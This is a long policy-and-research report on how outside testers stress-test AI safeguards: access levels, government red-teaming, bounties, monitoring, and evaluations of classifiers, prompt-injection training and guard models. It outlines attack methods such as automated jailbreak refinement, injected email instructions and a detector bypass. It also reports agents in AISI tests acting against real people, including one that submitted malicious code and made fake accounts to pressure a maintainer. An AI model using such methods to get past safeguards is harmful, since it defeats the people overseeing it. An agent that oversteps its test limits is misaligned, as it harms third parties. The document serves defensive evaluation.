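The random choices a safeguard makes for each input can legitimately stay secret, but they may add less protection than they seem to. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied three image defences that add random noise to each input. This randomness lets an attacker resubmit the same input until it gets through, as it does with text safeguards.

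To see how much protection the randomness added, Lucas and colleagues replaced the random noise with fixed patterns and repeated the gradient attacks. Two defences were about as robust as before. The third defence's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed pattern, but recovered fully when it alternated between three. Most of the protection therefore came from how the defences processed the noisy images, and little came from attackers being unable to predict the noise.

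Randomness can still make the work harder for attackers who learn from small changes in a system's responses, but it does the same to testers. Rate limits can hinder testers even more than attackers. In the scenarios where the search beat MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, it needed a median of 13 queries, so with a limit of 50 requests a day, an attacker who wants one success might need less than a day. A tester who runs the full search, with up to 64,000 queries, could need 1,280 days. Bans cause a similar problem, because a thorough test looks much like misuse.

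A test mode can remove these obstacles for approved testers while the public product keeps its protections. It fixes the random choices, lifts the rate limits and switches off automatic bans. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers of randomised defences consider providing a fixed version for evaluation.

A fixed version also makes new checks possible. Lucas and colleagues used a regular grid to search small slices of the possible changes to an image, then compared the results with those of a gradient search. On a defence known to hide its gradients, a single gradient search found 63% of the images that any method could defeat, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 92% and 98%. The much larger gap on the defended classifier showed that its gradients were misleading. Text has no equivalent grid, so testers of language models can't use this check directly.

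Testers should use several fixed settings, since a single one made the third image defence look weaker than it was. They should also record how many queries each success took, so that the developer can estimate how much the missing limits would have helped. In successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini, the search needed a median of 110 queries to get past MELON. If every query looked suspicious and the developer closed accounts after ten suspicious queries, an attacker would need about 11 accounts. If the developer later lowered the limit to five, it could update the estimate to 22 accounts without hiring the red team again.

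## What outside testers are given access to

A test mode is one of several things a developer can give outside testers. Their access can range from the public chatbot that everyone else uses to the model's weights.

| Access | What testers can establish | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Whether an ordinary user could use a particular attack | Almost anything, if their attacks fail |
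| Unlimited queries | How often a given kind of attack succeeds | Whether another kind would do better |
| Classifier scores | Which failed attempts came close | Why those attempts came close |
| Unprotected model | How much harm the safeguards prevent | How the safeguards reach their decisions |
| Design documents | Which components exist and what each should catch | Whether the components work as described |
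| Gradients and weights | How a probe does in the worst case, and what someone who retrained the model could do | Whether ordinary users could find the same weaknesses |

Each level of access usually includes the ones above it. Design documents are an exception, because a developer can show them to a tester who has only the public chatbot, and a tester who has the weights may never see them.

A successful attack on the public chatbot is hard to dispute because the tester has beaten the real product under the conditions every user faces, but a failed attack shows little because a rate limit or a ban may have ended it. With unlimited queries, testers can estimate how often a kind of attack succeeds. If 300 attempts of one kind all fail, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. After 30,000 failures, that upper bound falls to 0.01%, though neither bound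 applies to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

With access to an unprotected model, testers can measure how much of a good result is due to the safeguards. Suppose a tester sends 100 disguised requests to the full system and gets three harmful answers. If the unprotected model gives 90 harmful answers to the same requests, the safeguards stopped 87. If it gives five, the safeguards stopped two, and most of the requests failed because the disguise confused the model.

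### Why queries may not be enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Auditors who can only send queries also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

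White-box access lets testers use methods that queries can't replace. In a latent attack, for example, a tester changes the model's activations directly instead of the prompt. Unlike words, activations can change by small amounts. If no change within some range makes the model give a harmful answer, no prompt that produces activations in that range will either. A successful latent attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces the altered activations.

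Auditors can also retrain a model to look for abilities that its safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This kind of testing matters most when outsiders could retrain the model, either because the developer sells retraining as a service or because someone might steal the weights.

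White-box methods can sometimes provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but one with white-box access can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers on that basis. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

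Their claim that white-box attacks are stronger rests largely on evidence from image classifiers. They acknowledge that black-box attacks on language models can be competitive, and *The Attacker Moves Second* used gradients against only one of the 12 defences it tested. Gradients are therefore probably most useful for testing probes. The argument for studying components separately applies to every kind of safeguard, and testers don't need the weights to do so.

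*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs. Black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, and they carry fewer risks than deeper access. They work for any type of model, because auditors don't need to know how the model works inside. The two papers are compatible, because testers can use deeper access to find weaknesses, then use ordinary queries to check whether those weaknesses affect the finished product.

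Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had. This would burden developers very little. Without it, someone who reads that "outside experts found no serious weakness" can't tell whether those experts spent a week with the public chatbot or six months with access to the classifier's scores and design.

### What Anthropic gave government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of deep access. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The voluntary collaboration began with consultations and grew into ongoing tests of several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

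Anthropic gave the two institutes:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't yet released
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- the design of its safeguards, weaknesses it already knew about, and detailed rules on what the classifiers should block
- the classifiers' scores, as the tests ran

Testers could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against stronger and stronger protection. The company and the institutes also talked daily during critical phases. The list covers every level in the table except gradients and weights.

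The testers found that injected text could mislead the early classifiers and that some disguised or encoded requests got past them. Harmful material could also get through when split into harmless-looking pieces. CAISI and AISI built automated systems that improved attacks step by step, and one of these systems turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Another universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that the structure of its safeguards left them open to a class of similar attacks, so it rebuilt the structure rather than just block that one jailbreak.

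### Did the deeper access help?

Anthropic writes that deeper access led to "more sophisticated vulnerability discovery", that documents helped testers choose good targets, and that scores helped them refine their attacks. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and reports that this helped the institute's evaluations.

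The testers found serious weaknesses while they had this access, but neither account shows how many they would have found without it. Skilled government teams with months to work might have found the same universal jailbreaks by sending ordinary queries. Both sides also have reasons to call the partnership a success, since Anthropic wants credit for openness and AISI depends on companies' goodwill.

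Sharing early prototypes is the simplest to justify, because nobody can test an unreleased safeguard without being given it. Anthropic reports that testers found some of the weaknesses before release, when no user could yet exploit them. The case for sharing scores is plausible, because a program that improves attacks step by step needs a signal of which attempts came closer, but it could have used a signal other than the scores. Some evidence from elsewhere supports sharing design documents, since the automated search that attacked MELON did better with the paper and code.

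A developer could test the value of this access directly without much difficulty. It could split a red team at random, give both halves the same hours and goals, and show only one half the scores and documents. If that half found ten weaknesses and the other found three, the developer would know how much the access helped. If both found about the same number, it could stop sharing sensitive documents and lose little.

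OpenAI published an account at the same time, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. It reports that in July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These figures make the account easier to assess than Anthropic's, which gives more detail about access but no success rates or repair times.

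Access to one version also has to be followed by access to the next. AISI couldn't check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, for example.

### Bounties, contests and rules for reporting flaws

Developers can't give everyone their design documents, but they can invite many more people to attack the finished product. A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a qualifying flaw, and a public contest usually sets a deadline and ranks the entrants. Anthropic has challenged the public to bypass its classifiers. In its view, bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams uncover subtler flaws that take deep technical knowledge to find.

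A bounty can give entrants more access than the public has. In the competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, entrants could read each agent's reasoning, which many products hide. A company could also set up a separate test system that shows entrants a classifier's scores without revealing the classifier's design.

The main difficulty with a bounty is that it pays people only if they win. Suppose a company offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a skilled tester expects to spend 100 hours for a 5% chance of the prize. The expected payment is $1,250, or $12.50 an hour, and most people with that skill can earn far more elsewhere. The company might then report that nobody claimed the prize, even though the best testers never tried. Readers could better judge the result if the company also reported how many hours people spent and how experienced they were. Anthropic's 430-hour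 biosecurity bounty partly allows this.

Paying testers by the hour avoids this problem, and smaller prizes for partial successes reduce it. Partial successes are also useful evidence, because a jailbreak that works for one question in eight may be an early version of one that works for all eight.

Many flaws are found by people outside any testing programme, so developers also need rules for unsolicited reports. The rules should cover where to send a report, how soon to expect a reply, and when the finder may publish. Developers should also promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Without that promise, someone who finds a jailbreak by accident has a good reason to keep quiet. The promise should not cover publishing the harmful answers obtained by breaking a safeguard.

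### The UK's access dispute

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its deep access lasts only as long as companies and governments want it to. That access was interrupted in September 2026.

Anthropic had made one model, Mythos 5.1, available only to a group of American organisations. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, explaining that "they're American companies".

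The timing was bad for AISI. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before news of the request broke. AISI could still use released models like any other customer, but that would have given it the lowest level of access in the table, with no unprotected version and no chance to report a weakness before the public could exploit it.

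The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the change to lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) counts 17 days without access and concludes that AISI can no longer take access for granted.

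The restored access seems to be deep. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on testing before release, and the technical report behind it covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome, then introduced new voluntary evaluations by CAISI after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. The administration was also considering compulsory government reviews of all new models. CAISI's testing standards remained unclear, so a developer might not know what its model had to withstand.

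### Should access be a legal duty?

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These include the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee thinks the UK shouldn't rely on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

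In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. However, the government's AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

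On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. His main argument was that companies might respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

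Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because the leading American companies could delay a British launch more easily than British businesses could do without their models. But the September dispute shows that relying on goodwill can fail even when the companies are willing, since the request came from the White House. Under a British law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced both a legal duty and that request. They might have obeyed the law or postponed their British releases until the Americans had finished. A power that covers only models on sale in Britain would also do little for testing before release, which is when AISI's findings are most useful.

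Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A company doesn't have to provide this access for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

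An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and their value will depend heavily on what auditors can see. Casper and colleagues observe that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access, and that companies have lobbied to limit it. An auditor who reads a company's safety documents can check that it followed its own procedures, but needs access to the safeguards to find out whether they work.

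### Leaks and theft

Each extra person with access to a model's weights or design could leak them, and each extra computer that stores them gives thieves another target. If a developer has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a testing organisation with a full copy independently faces the same risk, the chance of theft from at least one of them that year is almost 4%.

Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model's weights on the developer's own computers. Testers could send in programs that use the gradients or activations, and they would receive only the results. They could develop these programs using a mock model and mock data, to which they'd have complete access.

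The developer would still have to check what the results reveal. A connection inside a neural network multiplies an activation by a weight. If a tester learns that the activation is 0.5 and the product is 0.15, the weight must be 0.3, and enough such pairs would reveal the whole model. But a small sample of the actual weights probably reveals very little. A rule against sharing weights would therefore block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

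Testers who need complete freedom could work at the developer's offices, on machines they can't copy from. Inspectors in other fields already work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also see confidential information, but contracts, training and conflict-of-interest laws limit what they can do with it. Casper and colleagues think similar measures could reduce the risk from AI auditors to about that from employees, who may take what they know to a competitor when they change jobs.

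Developers' own weak security may put model weights at greater risk than auditors do. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies couldn't prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, barring a few vetted testers from the building does little to protect the weights. The same weakness is also a reason not to send copies elsewhere.

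Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal is mainly for government contracts, but a developer could also use the list of certified firms to decide which testers to trust with access. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which should make it easier for a developer to support many testers with one system.

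### Accidents during tests

Deep access can also cause harm when nobody leaks or steals anything. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

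In one case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the case in a follow-up in October and reported that no harm resulted. Other organisations had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

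AISI was testing the agents' abilities, not a safeguard, but safeguard testers often need the same unprotected models. A short trial might not have revealed the danger. If every run had the same chance of such behaviour, about 8%, ten trial runs would have shown none of it 43% of the time. The real rate probably varied, because AISI ran the challenge with several models.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and the systems they run in.

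These changes make the tests less realistic. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. An agent without it may fail at a task it could complete outside the laboratory, and the test would then underestimate the danger. Testers can recover some realism by giving agents copies of real websites, or by allowing connections to a short list of addresses whose owners have agreed to take part. Live monitoring lets testers allow somewhat more access, provided the monitor can stop a run before the agent does any damage. Because the monitor is itself a safeguard, testers should try to make it fail before they rely on it.

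## Which deployed safeguards can be stress-tested

Five questions are a starting point for judging how testable a safeguard is. The table lists the answers for some of the best-known safeguards on language models and for one research method that protects models with downloadable weights.

| Safeguard | Has the developer published the mechanism? | Can outsiders query it? | Do any testers get scores or weights? | Have informed attackers tested it? | Are the results public? |
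|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 design (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, in a public challenge | Scores, for two government institutes | Yes | Mostly |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 design (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, in a bounty programme | Not disclosed | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Fable's safeguards (Anthropic) | What they block, but little about how | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes, at least by Anthropic | Partly |
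| Classifiers on GPT models (OpenAI) | In outline | Yes, as part of the product | Some non-public tools, for government testers | Yes | Partly |
| Gemini's training against prompt injection (Google) | In outline | Yes, as part of the product | Google's own team | Yes | Yes |
| Model Armor (Google) | No | Yes, as customers | Confidence scores | No, only attackers without the design | Yes, from outside researchers |
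| Llama Guard and PromptGuard (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Weights | Yes, for PromptGuard | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Weights | No known public test | Accuracy figures only |
| Tamper-resistant training (academic) | Yes, with code | Yes | Weights | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can query all of these safeguards in some form, so the safeguards differ much more on the third question than on the second. The companies with the most widely used models share scores or internal details only with their own teams and a few chosen testers.

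Many of the published failures are in the safeguards that are easiest to examine. Some of these safeguards are weaker, but those that are harder to examine have also had fewer chances to fail in public.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The 2025 design had two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models had written from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. A tester who has the constitution knows what each classifier is supposed to catch. Cunningham and colleagues report that the original system used 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

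In February 2025 Anthropic put a model with these classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all participants spent.

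The challenge proved that a universal jailbreak existed, which a smaller test could easily have missed. Participants also knew which levels they had passed, which gave them some useful feedback.

Later tests showed that the two classifiers could miss harm that was clear only from the question and answer together, because each received only half of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with a probe.

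People tested each version of the safeguard by trying to find one jailbreak that worked on eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
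|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own build of the 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| 2026 production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

No single comparison is very strong evidence. At the 2025 design's rate, for example, 226,000 attempts would produce two or fewer vulnerabilities about 21% of the time. Together, the three newer versions had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four versions were equally strong, the newer ones would do this well only about 5% of the time, so the redesign probably helped. The questions and prizes changed between tests, which adds some uncertainty.

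The result for the two-stage cascade shows how much depends on the testers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the production system in about 1,736 hours of testing, but they used the same method as the bounty.

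Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. One attack on the 2025 design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Developers shouldn't count on this loss as protection, because it disappears as models become more capable, according to newer research cited in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

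Stress-testing clearly improved the design, but it's harder to say what publication added. Anthropic's own testing uncovered the weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and government testers with private access found related ones. Publication let other developers copy the approach, which may be its main benefit. There is no public evidence that the published design helped attackers, or of how much Anthropic lost by showing it to competitors.

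### What protects Claude now

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

When Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, on 9 June, the safeguards passed some queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. Outsiders who run such tests on Fable are therefore mostly measuring the older model.

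Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

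After the restriction, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list has four groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The safeguards block the first two, which include ransomware and most penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Anthropic also drafted a five-level scale of jailbreak severity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and opened a reporting programme on the bounty platform HackerOne, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

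The list makes tests easier to interpret. If Fable answers a question about a common software flaw, a tester can check whether the classifier missed the question or Anthropic meant to allow it. Attackers can also use the list to see which requests the classifiers ignore, though they could learn much of that by sending ordinary queries. Nobody has published evidence that the list has helped attackers.

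Developers can change safeguards faster than testers can retest them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Any test from June or July was therefore run on a stricter system than the one people used in September. The change may not have made it any easier to get dangerous requests answered, but only a new test could establish that.

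### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI has published less about how its classifiers work. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as having two tiers. A fast filter picks out conversations on dangerous topics, such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute checks only those. Testers would therefore want to know how often the first filter gets the topic wrong. Anthropic's first tier looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

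They can't easily learn this from the finished product. AISI's testers, who had access to some non-public tools and details, found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a newsletter from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risk.

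Giving selected testers access has therefore led to repairs. The public can see that OpenAI blocked particular attacks, but not whether the fixes stopped similar ones. No public evidence shows that sharing with these testers leaked commercial secrets or helped attackers, or indicates whether publishing the full design would have led to more repairs.

### Gemini and prompt injection

Google has been unusually open about how it tests Gemini against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

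In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to send private information to an attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private information or exactly what the user will ask. An attack program therefore develops the instructions on invented conversations, and the researchers measure how often those instructions work on new ones. Instructions that work on only one conversation can't get a high score.

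Some attacks on Gemini use only its final output, while others use grey-box access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Shi and colleagues consider grey-box access realistic because outsiders can often estimate these probabilities indirectly.

Google first tested several added defences with fixed attacks, then adapted the attacks to each defence. Many defences that did well against the fixed attacks failed after small changes to the attack. Adapting the attacks keeps Google from relying on security through obscurity.

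The work also led Google to train Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks. Shi and colleagues report that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so a new model can be more capable but less secure than the one it replaces.

Training alone did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro from a strong outside attack. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in every scenario against the model with no added defence. Both studies tested the model without the other guardrails that Google puts around its products, so neither measures how well the complete product resists attack.

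Google keeps the design of Model Armor, the detector it sells to businesses, a secret, but the same search still beat it in most scenarios. Unlike with MELON, outsiders can't calculate how much protection the secrecy adds, because nobody has published a test by attackers who know the design. Secrecy may still protect Google's commercial interests, but there is no public evidence of how much.

### Guard models that anyone can download

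Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard are much easier to test because a tester can run them on a private computer, read their scores, calculate gradients and make millions of attempts without losing an account. The tester also bears most of the cost, instead of the company.

Outsiders can find flaws in a safeguard by examining its weights, as happened with PromptGuard, Meta's attack detector. Soon after Meta released it in July 2024, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence compared its weights with those of the model Meta had started from, and found a simple way to get attacks past the detector. Meta changed how the next version splits text into tokens, partly to resist this kind of manipulation. Without the weights, an outsider might have found the flaw by trial and error, but couldn't have made the comparison.

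The new version of the detector still missed most attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so finding and fixing one flaw didn't make it robust. A small detector may not capture enough of the meaning of its input.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Most guard models learn one policy during training, but this one takes a policy from the user as input and reasons about whether a text breaks it. The written reasoning can help testers work out why the model made a mistake. However, each new policy effectively creates a new safeguard, so testing the model with a fraud policy provides little evidence about how it would enforce a weapons policy.

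OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an approach it uses internally. Attackers could therefore practise on the downloadable version and then try their best attacks on OpenAI's own products. There seems to be no published study of whether such attacks transfer, and no published adaptive test of gpt-oss-safeguard itself. A company with both versions could test transfer fairly easily by taking attacks that succeed against one and trying them on the other.

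A system that uses an unmodified guard model has that model's weaknesses. If the business running the system adds a second safeguard, outsiders also need access to that safeguard to test the whole system.

### Protections trained into open-weight models

People who download a model can skip its filters and undo its refusal training with a little retraining. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

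Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a model's protection survive retraining. During development, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusted the original weights so that the attack would work less well. The method searches for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L₁ after an attack on θ) + λ₂ × L₂(θ).

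L₁ is low when the model stays safe after the attack, and L₂ is low when it keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Without L₂, the method could achieve a low L₁ by making the model useless.

With an early choice of L₁, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered and succeeded. This failure resembles an obfuscated gradient. Tamirisa and colleagues noticed it because they could follow the attacker's progress at every step. A different L₁ then stopped the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

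Tamirisa and colleagues tested their finished models against up to 26 attacks, which varied in computing power, data and training settings. Many of the attacks hadn't been used in training. The protection withstood hundreds of steps of retraining, far more than earlier methods did, and the team released its code and models so that others could check the results.

In December 2024 a group led by Princeton researchers retested this method and a similar one. They found that modest changes to the test setup could undo protection that had looked durable, and that the choice of random seed could affect a result. In 2025 Zora Che and colleagues reported that retraining could reverse the effects of current methods for removing dangerous knowledge within 16 steps. The methods they tested included tamper-resistant training.

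So 26 attackers weren't enough, even though the original team had tried hard to find strong ones and had added new ones when some broke early versions of the defence. The number of attackers matters less than how much they differ, and attackers chosen by the defence's designers may all miss the same weakness. Publishing the code and weights let outsiders correct the original result within months. It also gave malicious users access to the models, but these were research models, and there is no public evidence that anyone misused them.

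### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies' own results are hard to compare because each company tests different safeguards in a different way. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard comparing how several companies' models responded to the same attacks. Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests, started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, or "variants". They chose 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

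They used 360 harmful requests, split equally among five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per subject and dropped it for that subject if it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining variants on 24 requests, then on all 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. A variant with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so this screening probably discarded few good attacks.

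| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The averages of $58 and $278 are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend, allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Their estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

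All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking stayed the same when the team changed its assumptions, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Language models graded the replies. In a check against 600 human labels, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, since people who read 200 replies from slightly older Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

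### Does a high cost show that a safeguard is strong?

The $14,200 figure reflects the limit of what the test could detect. If 3 in 1,000 variants worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working variant about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues found none, so they assume that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work, which means an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The $14,200 bound therefore implies a cost of about $43 per variant.

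With 10,000 variants and no successes, the same calculation would give a bound of about $142,000, even though the safeguards would be no stronger. The bound for Grok and Gemini in biology is also $14,200, but the test was too small to show whether Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Claude's.

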